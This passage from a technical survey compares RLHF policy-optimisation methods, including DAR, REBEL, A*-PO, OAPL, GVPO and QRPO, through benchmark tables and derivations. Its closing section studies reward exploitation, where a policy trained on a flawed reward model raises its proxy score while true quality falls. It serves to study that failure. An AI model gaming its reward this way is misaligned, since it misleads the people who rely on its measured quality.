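| GRPO | 83.0% ± 1.0 | 86.9% ± 0.4 | 85.5% ± 0.5 | 85.15% |
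| DAR | 98.3% ± 0.6 | 93.2% ± 0.5 | 85.8% ± 0.4 | 92.42% |

DAR's mean is 7.3 points above GRPO's. DAR is most directly comparable with GRPO, RLOO and PPO because all four learn from the judge's scores. The online preference methods learn from the judge's choices between two responses, which are less accurate. On a sample of the TL;DR data, Qwen2-72B-Instruct's scores matched human preferences 75.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for its direct choices. On the harmlessness data, the figures were 73.9% and 67.2%. Some of DAR's lead over online DPO and SLiC may therefore come from better labels.

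He and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. Qwen2.5-7B was the policy, Qwen3-32B scored its responses, and GPT-5.1 judged the results.

| Method | TL;DR | Helpful | Harmless | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 60.7% ± 5.8 | 61.7% ± 1.0 | 72.5% ± 3.8 | 65.0% |
| RLOO | 68.8% ± 1.5 | 84.5% ± 0.5 | 76.6% ± 1.6 | 76.7% |
| GRPO | 68.3% ± 1.7 | 77.7% ± 0.8 | 79.6% ± 1.7 | 75.2% |
| DAR | 80.1% ± 0.6 | 86.5% ± 0.5 | 81.3% ± 0.4 | 82.6% |

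DAR again came first on all three tasks, with a mean score 5.9 points above RLOO's. This makes it unlikely that the first result depended on the particular judge used. The policies and judges are still similar, however, because both policies are Qwen models with 7 billion parameters and both sets of training scores came from larger Qwen models.

A third experiment used a reward model trained on human preferences. The policy was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and the prompts came from HelpSteer2, a dataset about helpful answers. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations out of 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 compares single answers with those of π_0 and corrects for length.

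| Method | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | MT-Bench, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | AlpacaEval wins against π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.334 | 7.769 | – |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the best of four | 8.378 | 7.838 | 49.8% |
| RLOO | 8.409 | 7.893 | 52.3% |
| GRPO | 8.425 | 7.856 | 50.5% |
| DAR | 8.538 | 7.931 | 54.2% |

DAR leads here too, but by much less. It beats RLOO on MT-Bench by 0.13 points with one judge and 0.04 with the other, and He and colleagues give no error estimates for these scores. In an earlier HelpSteer2 experiment in *Direct Advantage Regression*, the gap was 0.02 points, with reported errors of about 0.07 for each method. The AlpacaEval result is stronger, with a lead of 1.9 points over RLOO and standard errors of about 0.2. DAR achieved its scores while barely lengthening the model's answers, which averaged 1,358 characters on MT-Bench, compared with 1,340 for the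 starting model and 1,580 for RLOO.

### How much of the lead comes from summarisation

In the first experiment, DAR beat GRPO by 15.2 points on TL;DR summarisation, 6.2 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, where their intervals overlap. Summarisation accounts for 70% of the difference between their means. On the two dialogue tasks alone, DAR averages 89.5%, which is 1.8 points above the best baseline, online SLiC (87.7%). RLOO averages 86.5% and GRPO 86.2%.

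The pattern is similar with the newer models. DAR's lead over RLOO is 11.3 points on TL;DR and averages 3.3 on the dialogue tasks. The dialogue lead is about three points in both experiments, so it is probably real, but it is less than half of the 7.3 points in the headline comparison.

The earlier paper suggests that DAR's large advantage over GRPO at summarising may not depend on exponential weights or a penalty for leaving π_0. It includes a RAFT-like baseline that uses neither and repeatedly fine-tunes on the best of four sampled responses. On TL;DR, this baseline won 98.1% of comparisons, against 98.3% for DAR. He and colleagues kept the DAR figure in the later paper's main table but left out this baseline.

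Length may partly explain these win rates. The two methods with win rates of 98% produced the longest summaries, averaging 409 characters for the filtered model and 250 for DAR, compared with 207 for online DPO, 162 for RLOO and 146 for PPO. Longer summaries can cover more of a post, so the judge may have had good reason to prefer them, but the result is weak evidence about whether a second KL penalty helps.

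Filtering did less well on the other two tasks, winning 88.3% of comparisons on helpfulness and 84.4% on harmlessness, while DAR won 92.7% and 85.8% in the same paper. Averaged over the three tasks, filtering won 90.2%, about 2 points below DAR and 5 above the GRPO figure from the later paper. Filtering may therefore be the most informative comparison for DAR, and the gap between them is small except on helpfulness.

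### Where repeated updates lead

The closed-form solution describes one round, in which the reference is partly the current policy. Substituting the solution into itself shows what happens over many rounds. This derivation, which He and colleagues do not give, assumes that the reward stays fixed and that each round fits its target exactly.

Suppose the current policy is proportional to π_0 exp(c_t r) for some number c_t. This is true at the start, with c_0 = 0. The next policy is then proportional to

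π_0^α ( π_0 exp(c_t r) )^(1−α) exp(r/β) = π_0 exp( ( (1 − α) c_t + 1/β ) r )

so the policy keeps the same form, and only the number changes:

c_(t+1) = (1 − α) c_t + 1/β

The sequence converges to c = 1/(αβ), and each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − α. The final policy is π_0 exp(r/(αβ))/Z(x), which is the optimum of the ordinary RLHF objective with a KL coefficient of αβ. This is because once the policy stops changing, π equals π_t, so the second penalty is zero and only the first, αβ KL(π || π_0), remains.

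In the toy case with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the final coefficient is 0.5.

| Round | A | B | C | Ordinary coefficient with the same optimum | Average reward | KL from π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | – | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.340 | 0.508 | 0.67 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.306 | 0.587 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.86 |
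| Limit | 0.073 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 0.50 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

At the limit, the two factors in DAR's weight cancel, so every response in the toy case has the same weight, 0.59. The loss then becomes plain fine-tuning on the policy's own samples, which on average leaves the policy unchanged. Taking only a few gradient steps per round slows convergence but does not change the limit.

Similar methods have a longer history in game theory. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes magnetic mirror descent, which penalises distance from a fixed policy called the magnet and limits each step from the current policy. Learning in two-player games can cycle without the magnet, but a uniform magnet makes it converge exponentially fast in simple games. *Configurable Mirror Descent* (2024) writes the objective as an expected value minus the distances from the magnet and the current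 policy. DAR's objective has the same structure, with π_0 as the magnet, αβ as its strength and 1/((1 − α)β) as the step size. The gap shrinks by a constant factor, which is called linear convergence and which *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies in a more general setting.

The geometric mixture had also appeared in work on human feedback. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a preference model in place of reward scores and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Its algorithm updates from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, and the paper proves that the latest policy converges. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends a similar update to conversations with several turns. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) gives a good argument for the second penalty,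 which is that updates are unstable if each one chooses the policy that does best against the current one and penalizes only leaving the reference. He et al. describe their study as the first analysis of the balance between the two restraints. The earlier papers had already combined them, so DAR's more specific contribution is to apply the combination to reward scores and turn it into a weighted fine-tuning loss.

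### Reaching beyond the starting model

He and colleagues say the dual-KL objective lets the policy explore beyond the support of the reference. Strictly, the support of π_0 is the set of responses to which it gives nonzero probability. Like the ordinary objective, DAR cannot take the policy outside this set, because π_0 is a factor in the mixed reference. He and colleagues avoid the issue in their proofs by assuming that π_0 gives every response nonzero probability.

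Every policy in the last table is the optimum of the ordinary objective for some coefficient, so under exact updates a lower coefficient would reach anything that DAR reaches. The moving reference gradually weakens the pull towards π_0, from β in the first round to αβ at the end. The paper's claim may be a looser one, that DAR reaches good responses which π_0 gives too rarely for PPO to find.

The gradual route does make sampling more efficient. If training reached the final policy in one step, as offline weighting does, 100 weighted samples would be worth about 22 unweighted ones. With DAR, they are worth 56 in the first round, 88 in the second and 97 in the third. Good responses also turn up more often. The chance that eight samples contain no C falls from 43% with the reference to 3% with the policy after the first round. This is an advantage over fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, though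 PPO already has much of it.

The coefficients in the main experiment pull the final policy only very weakly toward π_0. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, αβ is 0.005, and it applies to standardised rewards. At convergence, the probability ratio of a response to one that scores one standard deviation lower would be e^200 times the ratio under π_0. Training probably stops long before that. If so, the learning rate and the number of batches limit the policy's distance from π_0 more than the formula for the optimum suggests.

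Standardising the advantages also changes the theory, because the reward is no longer fixed. If the toy prompt made up the whole batch, the policy would never reach an equilibrium at α = 0.5 and β = 1. As C became more likely, the standard deviation of the rewards would fall, which would keep the standardised advantages large and move C's probability towards 1. The effect should be weaker in a real batch as long as some prompts still produce answers of varied quality.

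### What the cap does to the weights

The published settings also make the weights much cruder than the formula suggests. At β = 0.05, the advantage weight is exp(20A), where A is the standardised advantage. It reaches the cap of 20 when

A = 0.05 × log 20 = 0.15

Any response more than 0.15 standard deviations above average therefore has the same weight of 20, leaving aside the regularization weight. The paper does not include this calculation or the derivation of the resting point.

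| Standardised advantage | Weight before the cap | Weight used |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 22,026 | 20 |
| 1.00 | 485 million | 20 |

If advantages follow a bell curve, about 44% of responses have the full weight, another 44% have a weight below 0.05, and 12% fall in between. Minimizing the loss is therefore close to fine-tuning only on the responses that score above average. Suppose the judge gives four responses scores of 6, 8, 8 and 9, and the standard deviation is 1. The average is 7.75, so the two 8s and the 9 all have the full weight of 20, while the 6 has almost none. Best-of-four filtering, by contrast, would train only on the 9.

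The regularization weight softens this slightly. When training has made a response more likely than it was under π_0, the response needs a higher advantage to reach the cap:

A = 0.15 + 0.005 log( π_t(y|x) / π_0(y|x) )

For a response that has become e^20 (about 500 million) times as likely, the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The KL penalty towards the starting model therefore acts mainly by slowly raising the threshold. It still matters, because removing it (α = 0) led to overlong answers, some without a proper ending.

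The tuning experiments also suggest that the exact size of the weights matters little. In the earlier paper, results were nearly as good with β at 0.01 or 0.03 as at 0.05, even though at 0.01 the cap applies to any response more than 0.03 standard deviations above average. Results were worse at 0.1, which gives the weights more room to vary. DAR also did nearly as well with one response per prompt as with several, although the weights can then only favour some prompts over others, not compare responses to the same prompt.

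This makes the success of best-of-four filtering on TL;DR less surprising. The two methods still differ in ways that could explain DAR's lead on helpfulness. DAR keeps every response that is clearly above average, so it learns from more of each batch, and it is somewhat constrained to stay near π_0. It also took four gradient steps per batch, while the filtering baseline run by He and colleagues took only one.

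The HelpSteer2 experiment used quite different settings, with α and β both at 0.5. The cap applies only to responses at least 1.5 standard deviations above average, which would be about 7% of them on a bell curve. A response one standard deviation above average has a weight of 7.4, and one standard deviation below, 0.14. The final coefficient, αβ, is 0.25, or 50 times as large as in the main experiment. This experiment is the better test of DAR as the theory describes it. DAR won 54.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the starting model, compared with 49.8% for best-of-four filtering, so graded weights, the stronger restraint or both may have helped.

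### The reward–KL plots

He and colleagues also varied β for each method and plotted reward against KL divergence, to compare the methods at equal distances from their reference. DAR's curve lies above those of PPO, RLOO and GRPO on all three tasks. They take this as strong evidence that the moving reference gives a better trade-off between reward and distance.

The horizontal axis, however, measures different things for different methods. For DAR it shows the interpolated divergence, which weights the divergence from π_0 by α and the divergence from the current policy by 1 − α. The plots use α = 0.1, so nine tenths of the weight is on the divergence from a very recent policy, which is usually small. If DAR had converged to the toy example's limiting policy, whose KL divergence from the reference is 1.06, its interpolated divergence would be about 0.11. An ordinary method with the same policy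 would be plotted at 1.06, about ten times further to the right.

The shift alone could therefore make DAR look better at the same divergence. It does not affect the height of the curves. DAR's peak reward was higher than the other methods' on TL;DR and helpfulness and about level with the best on harmlessness, though the scores came from the same model that supplied the training rewards. The plot comparing PPO with its two dual-penalty variants may have the same flaw, since the paper does not specify which divergence it uses for them.

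Plotting every method against KL(π || π_0) would give a fairer comparison. If each method optimised its objective exactly, all the points would fall on a single curve, because DAR and the ordinary objective lead to the same family of policies. Any gap between methods would come from how well each one optimises in practice, including its step control and gradient noise.

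## Regression on reward differences and optimal advantages

DAR uses the closed-form optimum to decide how much weight each response gets. The same formula, rearranged as for DPO, can instead give each response a target:

β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

The right-hand side is a number for each response, so ordinary least squares can train the policy until its log-ratio matches that number. UNA does this with Z(x) set to 1, which led to the wrong policy in the toy case. Other regression methods handle Z(x) more carefully.

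### REBEL

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, remove Z(x) by comparing two responses to the same prompt, as DPO does. But DPO learns only which response won, while REBEL (short for regression to relative reward based RL) fits the size of the reward gap. In each round the current policy π_t writes a response y, and a second response y′ comes from the same policy or from a fixed dataset. The loss for the pair is

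L_REBEL = ( βh − ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) )²

h = log( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − log( π_θ(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) )

In the first round of the toy case, π_t is still the reference policy. C scores 2 and A scores 0, so at β = 1 the target for h is 2. The odds of C against A should rise by a factor of e², from 0.17 to 1.23, which is their ratio under π*. For B against A, the target is 1. If a step overshoots the target, the error changes sign and the next step pulls the policy back. IPO's loss also has a target, but it is the same for every pair.

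As with DPO, a policy that mostly answers B can fit the pair of C and A perfectly. Pairs that include B rule out such a policy, and REBEL usually gets these pairs because it samples answers from the policy.

This loss keeps the new policy close to π_t rather than to the starting model. If every fit were exact, each round would multiply the policy by exp(r/β), as in DAR with α = 0. C's probability would be 0.34 after one round, 0.66 after two and 0.86 after three, and would keep approaching 1. The published algorithm has no separate term to prevent this, although a user can subtract a KL penalty from the reward, as in PPO. Gao and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a policy tied only to the starting model can move around within the permitted region without steadily improving.

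They also prove a guarantee for inexact fits. After T rounds, the best policy found falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most about

√(1/T) + √(Cε)

where ε is the average squared error of the fits, and C is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the comparison policy and under the source of y′. If the reference supplies y′ in the toy case and the comparison policy always answers C, this ratio is 10. For long responses it can be enormous, so the bound is more useful for showing what matters than for predicting the size of the shortfall.

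### REBEL on human preferences

Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using reward models learned from human preferences. GPT-4 compared the Pythia models' summaries of 600 test posts with human-written ones.

| Method | Wins, 1.4B | Wins, 2.8B | Reward score, 2.8B | KL from the start, 2.8B | Wins, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 24.9% | 28.2% | −0.38 | – | 45.2% |
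| DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 | 68.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 | 77.6% |
| RLOO, four samples | – | – | – | – | 77.9% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 | 78.1% |

The comparison with iterative DPO is the most informative, because the two methods shared an implementation and differed only in the loss and in whether they used the full reward gap. REBEL beat iterative DPO by 7 to 8 points. It beat PPO by about 3 points at the smaller model sizes, with a slightly larger KL divergence. At 6.9 billion parameters, it led PPO by only half a point, less than the variation between REBEL's seeds, and the PPO and RLOO figures came from other papers.

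In a chat experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. DPO and the first round of REBEL trained on the same pairs. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.9% for DPO and 48.3% for REBEL, but the uncorrected rates were almost equal, at 41.6% and 41.8%. By the third round, REBEL's AlpacaEval score had risen to 49.7%, but its Arena-Hard score had fallen from 34.5% to 30.0%. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the prompts. A policy would also be likely to drift when its anchor moves every round.

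Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, address a different problem: a model's users may want different things from the people who labelled its training data. Their method, DRO-REBEL, minimises the worst average REBEL loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the training data. When KL divergence measures that distance, the method gives more weight to training pairs with large errors. Sahu and Wells prove that, with n pairs and d parameters, the squared error in the parameters can shrink roughly as d/n, the same rate as without robustness. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features, which is not true of a language model. They report better results than earlier robust and ordinary methods on several tests with shifted preferences, including one on Anthropic's dialogue data. If a pair has a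 large error because its reward is wrong, however, the extra weight makes that mistake more influential.

### A*-PO

The alternative to cancelling Z(x) is to estimate it. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, define the optimal value of a prompt as

V*(x) = β log E[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ], with y sampled from π_ref

This is β log Z(x), written as an average that samples from the reference policy can estimate. Their method, A*-PO, has two stages.

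1. The reference policy writes N responses to every training prompt. The software scores them, averages exp(r/β), and takes β times the logarithm to get an estimate V̂*(x).
2. The current policy writes one response per prompt and takes a few gradient steps on the loss ( β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − ( r(x, y) − V̂*(x) ) )². Then it writes new responses.

In the toy case at β = 1, V* is 0.77, so the targets r − V*, called optimal advantages, are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23 for A, B and C. These are the logarithms of the exact weights in offline weighted fine-tuning. V* stays fixed throughout training, whereas PPO's advantage must be re-estimated as the policy changes.

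The targets are signed, which weighted fine-tuning lacks when all its weights are positive. A's target is negative, so the loss pushes A down directly, and it stops pushing once A's probability reaches 0.28. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) gives an identity that makes the two parts of the loss visible. For a fixed advantage Â and an anchor policy π_old, minimising the squared error is the same as maximising

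Â log π_θ(y|x) − (β/2) ( log( π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) )²

The first term is fine-tuning with a signed weight, and the second penalises movement in either direction. A single squared error therefore contains both the reward signal and the penalty.

### Why the source of the samples matters less

Every squared error is zero at π*, so π* minimizes the regression loss wherever the responses come from. Their source changes only how much each error counts. Suppose a toy dataset contained 5% A, 5% B and 90% C. The optimal policy under weighted fine-tuning would answer C 97% of the time, because it reweights the data distribution, while the optimal policy under regression would still answer C 34% of the time.

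The result holds only if the data cover every response that matters. *GVPO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) proves that a related loss has a unique solution if the sampler gives some probability to every response the reference can give. Language models meet this condition in theory, but a finite sample never contains every response. If the toy data held only A and C, A*-PO's targets would still set A to 0.28 and C to 0.34, which leaves the correct 0.38 for B. The policy that mostly answers B would therefore have a large loss. With only A in the data, however, the remaining 0.72 could be split between B and C in any way.

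The policy must also be able to represent π*. The limited model from the earlier example cannot, because it has to give A and C equal probability. With β = 0.5, least squares gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.11, 0.77 and 0.11 if the samples come from the reference, and 0.39, 0.21 and 0.39 if they come from π*. No such policy makes all the errors zero, so which errors the fit tolerates depends on the choice of samples.

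Brantley and colleagues assume that the model can represent π*, that the log-ratios are bounded, and that the reference policy solves every problem with at least some minimum probability. Under these assumptions, the policy approaches the optimum without any special exploration. The bound on the shortfall from estimating V* shrinks with the fourth root of N, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

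### A*-PO on mathematics

Brantley and colleagues tested A*-PO only on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They estimated V* from eight reference responses per prompt. The table shows accuracy on 500 competition problems for Qwen2.5 models trained on similar problems.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | KL from the start, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8% | 50.8% | 62.8% | – |
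| PPO | 57.0% | 65.8% | 74.4% | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 57.8% | 67.0% | 74.6% | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 57.8% | 66.2% | 76.2% | 0.078 |

A*-PO stayed closest to the starting model at every size, but its accuracy was about the same as the others'. At 7 billion parameters, it solved eight more problems than REBEL on one benchmark, and REBEL was level or slightly ahead on the other three. GRPO had only two samples per prompt, so its advantages could only be −1, 0 or 1. It might have done better with larger groups.

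A second experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes long chains of reasoning. Across four mathematics competitions, A*-PO solved an average of 21.6% of problems per attempt, compared with 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. With 32 attempts per problem, PPO solved 55.0% of problems at least once and A*-PO solved 50.8%. The main practical advantage of A*-PO was that it needed fewer resources to train.

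### OAPL and old data

Large training systems often use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. The generator's copy of the policy may be several updates behind, and even with identical weights the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text. PPO and GRPO correct for the difference with probability ratios, which can become very large or very small.

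Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, accept that the policy generating responses differs from the one being trained. Their method, OAPL, uses A*-PO's loss but replaces π_ref with the generating policy, which lags behind the trained one. It estimates V* from the group of responses that this lagged policy generated for each prompt. The trainer makes L updates on these responses, then copies its new weights to the generator and discards the old data. OAPL does not penalize distance from the starting model, so, like REBEL, it limits how far the policy moves in each stage of training, but not in total.

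The regression loss needs no clipping and no probability ratio as a multiplier. Ritter and colleagues point out that PPO's clip can't reliably reverse a step that was too large. A squared error grows with distance from the target in either direction, so later steps can correct an overshoot.

On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained using OAPL with L = 50 was more accurate than one trained using GRPO, whose data could be at most one update old. This was true on all three benchmarks, with one, five or ten attempts per problem. The OAPL model also kept its answers more varied, and training was still stable at L = 100. The comparison uses each run's highest accuracy, which makes both methods look better.

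In the coding experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each programming prompt, and the team trained on this fixed set for about 400 updates before generating any more. After a second round on 4,000 prompts, the model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same base with a modified GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses, while DeepCoder used about 650,000, or 580,000 if the shorter responses from its early training count as half.

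This is good evidence that regression can learn from old data, but weaker evidence that it beats GRPO on code. DeepCoder was an existing model rather than a matched run. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce its published score of 60.6%, and they reported the best of four OAPL checkpoints, chosen by score on the test problems. In *KARL* (2026), another team used OAPL to train knowledge agents. They generated responses in large batches and reused them across several updates, and across separate training runs when tuning the settings.

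### Errors in V*

Estimating V* is easy when rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy sometimes succeeds, but it can be very hard with scores from a reward model. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z(x) needs about 10^40 samples. It needs so many because the average of exp(10r) depends mostly on responses about ten standard deviations above the mean, which no practical sample would include. The true V* in this example is 5, but the estimate can't exceed the highest reward in the sample, which is typically only about 1.4 with eight samples.

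A*-PO and OAPL reduce the noise by using a large β to estimate V* and a small one in the loss. A*-PO uses 0.5 and 0.001, and OAPL uses 1 and 0.001. This makes the estimate steadier, but the two halves of the loss no longer belong to the same objective. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time. At β = 0.001, V* is 0.9993, and the target for correct answers is to double their probability. With β = 1, V* is 0.62, which leaves correct answers an advantage of 0.38. Dividing by 0.001 gives a target log-ratio of 380, although answers that already have half the probability can do no more than double. No policy can reach zero loss, so the guarantee about the minimiser doesn't apply to the published settings. (Neither paper gives this calculation.)

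The mismatch probably does little harm in A*-PO because its samples are almost always fresh. When samples are fresh, any constant added to V* cancels out of the average gradient, as a baseline does in REINFORCE. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) shows that in that case, the gradient of this kind of squared loss equals that of the ordinary reverse-KL objective, up to a constant factor. As tested, A*-PO is close to REINFORCE with a precomputed baseline and a very weak KL penalty.

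OAPL's data can be hundreds of updates old, so the error doesn't cancel. But using a large β makes V* too low, which adds the same amount to every advantage for a given prompt. Expanding the square shows that this adds plain fine-tuning on the lagged policy's own responses, which pulls the trained policy back towards the lagged one. This may help explain why OAPL remained stable.

A cruder approach is to treat V* as a constant, which, according to Ritter and colleagues, is what the method behind the Starling-7B chat model does. Gao and colleagues used REBEL to train a model with Starling's base model, reward model and prompts, and compared the result with the released Starling model. The REBEL model scored 8.06 on MT-Bench and Starling scored 7.43. On AlpacaEval, the REBEL model had a higher length-corrected win rate (17.3% against 14.7%) but a lower uncorrected one (12.8% against 14.2%).

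### GVPO and trajectory balance

A group of responses can supply the missing constant without any exponential. GVPO, by Zhang and colleagues, subtracts the group average from both the rewards and the log-ratios. The weight on the log-probability gradient of response i is then proportional to

w_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) − β( ℓ_i − mean(ℓ) )

where ℓ_i is the response's log-ratio to an anchor policy. The weights in each group add up to zero, so β log Z(x) cancels. With two responses, this is REBEL's loss up to a constant factor. The table uses the same group of four toy responses as the earlier comparison of RLOO and GRPO, with β = 1.

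| Response | GRPO advantage | GVPO weight at the start | GVPO weight at π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.90 | −0.75 | 0 |
| A | −0.90 | −0.75 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 1.51 | 1.25 | 0 |

GRPO would give these four responses the same advantages at any stage of training, and it relies on other terms to limit how far the policy moves. GVPO's weights shrink as the policy approaches its target. In the published algorithm, the anchor is the policy from the previous step, so each round sets a new target and the starting model drops out of the objective, as in REBEL and OAPL. *GVPO++* (2026) extends the method to on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's judgement of the model's responses.

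Researchers on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce objects such as molecules in proportion to a reward, arrived at nearly the same loss and call it trajectory balance. For a language model it is

( log Z(x) + log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β )²

which is A*-PO's loss divided by β². A common version called VarGrad estimates log Z(x) as the group average of r/β − log(π_θ/π_ref). In the toy case this estimate averages 0.5 at the start, below the true 0.77. But at the optimum every response gives exactly 0.77, so the estimate corrects itself as training proceeds. Fawkes and Hartford note that the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models used a simpler form, with the group's mean reward in place of this estimate and the sampling policy as the anchor. That is accurate only while the policy stays close to the one that wrote the responses.

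*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system in which some machines keep adding responses to a shared store while another trains on responses selected from it by reward or age. The system was tested on mathematics, preference tuning and automated searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. The paper reports better results than strong baselines, and faster training.

Fawkes and Hartford object that the squared loss inherits reverse KL's tendency to make a policy settle on a few likely responses when it can't match the whole target. They derive a family of alternative losses with the same minimiser. If Δ is log π_θ − log π*, the squared loss is Δ²/2, and the version that corresponds to forward KL is Δ + e^(−Δ) − 1. For a good response that the policy gives too rarely, with Δ = −2, the squared loss is 2.0 and the forward-KL version is 4.4. They found that losses of this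 type kept policies more varied, including in language-model training.

### QRPO

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), by Matrenok and colleagues, changes the reward so that Z(x) is known exactly. It replaces a response's score with the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If ties are rare, these new rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference, whatever the original scores looked like. The partition function is then the same for every prompt:

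Z = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

The policy can fit each response, on old or new data, without a second response to compare it with. Under the formula, when β is small, even the best possible response can become only about 1/β times as likely as under the reference, or about ten times as likely at β = 0.1. An absurdly high score from a faulty reward model therefore has no more effect than any other score that ranks first.

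A drawback of QRPO is that it ignores how much better one response is than another. In the toy case, A, B and C would have rewards of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, so the gap between B and C is a third of the gap between A and B, although the original gaps were equal. (With only three responses, Z also needs a separate formula.) A prompt whose answers are all about equally good gets the same spread of rewards as one with clear differences, much as in GRPO. Further transformations can restore some of the shape of the original reward distribution. QRPO also requires generating and scoring reference responses for every prompt in advance, and using more of them gives better results.

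For general chat, Matrenok and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models on two datasets and tried more than 200 settings for each method. They report that QRPO consistently scored higher than DPO, REBEL and SimPO on both the reward model and AlpacaEval. QRPO and REBEL also showed less bias toward long answers than DPO and SimPO, which they attribute to using the reward directly. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 20.9% to 32.7% with QRPO, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO. REBEL did better than DPO on summaries and chat but worse here, so fitting the reward gap is not always better than using only the preference. The main comparisons did not include PPO or GRPO.

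### Long responses and learned rewards

The log-ratio in all these losses is a sum over every token, so its size depends on the response's length. If each token becomes 1% more likely, the log-ratio is 0.24 for a 24-token summary and 163 for a response of 16,384 tokens, the limit in OAPL's mathematics experiments. At β = 1, the longer response's log-ratio would contribute 163 to the prediction, far more than a reward of 0 or 1, and squaring the error would make this worse. At β = 0.001, it would contribute only 0.16. Long reasoning therefore seems to require a very small β, which makes the penalty very weak. The same error multiplies every token's gradient, so the loss doesn't indicate where in a response a mistake occurred. Gao and colleagues leave open whether another loss would work better than the squared one.

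The tests with the oldest data all use mathematics and code. Neither Brantley and colleagues nor Ritter and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences. Such a model is harder for both methods to use because its scores have no fixed upper limit, which makes V* difficult to estimate, and because repeated training on the same responses gives the policy more chances to fit errors in the scores. REBEL and QRPO have encouraging results with learned rewards, but mostly on models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. REBEL's Arena-Hard score also fell after the first round, which raises doubt about how long such training can safely continue.

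## Whether one objective restrains reward exploitation

PPO, VAR, DAR and A*-PO use very different losses, but in the ideal case each one produces a policy of the form π_ref exp(r/β)/Z(x). DPO produces a policy of the same form, where r is the reward implied by the preference labels. Any error in r becomes part of that policy. A unified loss can therefore reduce reward exploitation only if training stops before reaching this optimum or converges to a different policy.

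In the toy case, suppose the reward model gives C a 2 when it deserves a 0. B is then the only good answer, so the policy's true average quality equals the probability it gives to B.

| β | Average score from the reward model | True average quality | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.27 | 1.06 |
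| 0.25 | 1.94 | 0.05 | 2.02 |

As β falls, the score keeps rising, but true quality peaks near β = 1 and then drops below its starting level. Every method that reaches the exact optimum gets these results, whatever loss function it uses.

### The early over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in GPT-3 models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models learned from those labels. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy then trained against a proxy with PPO, and the gold model scored its answers. With d as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score followed

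gold score = d ( a − b log d )

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a, so the policy could move further before quality fell. A larger policy did not over-optimise more.

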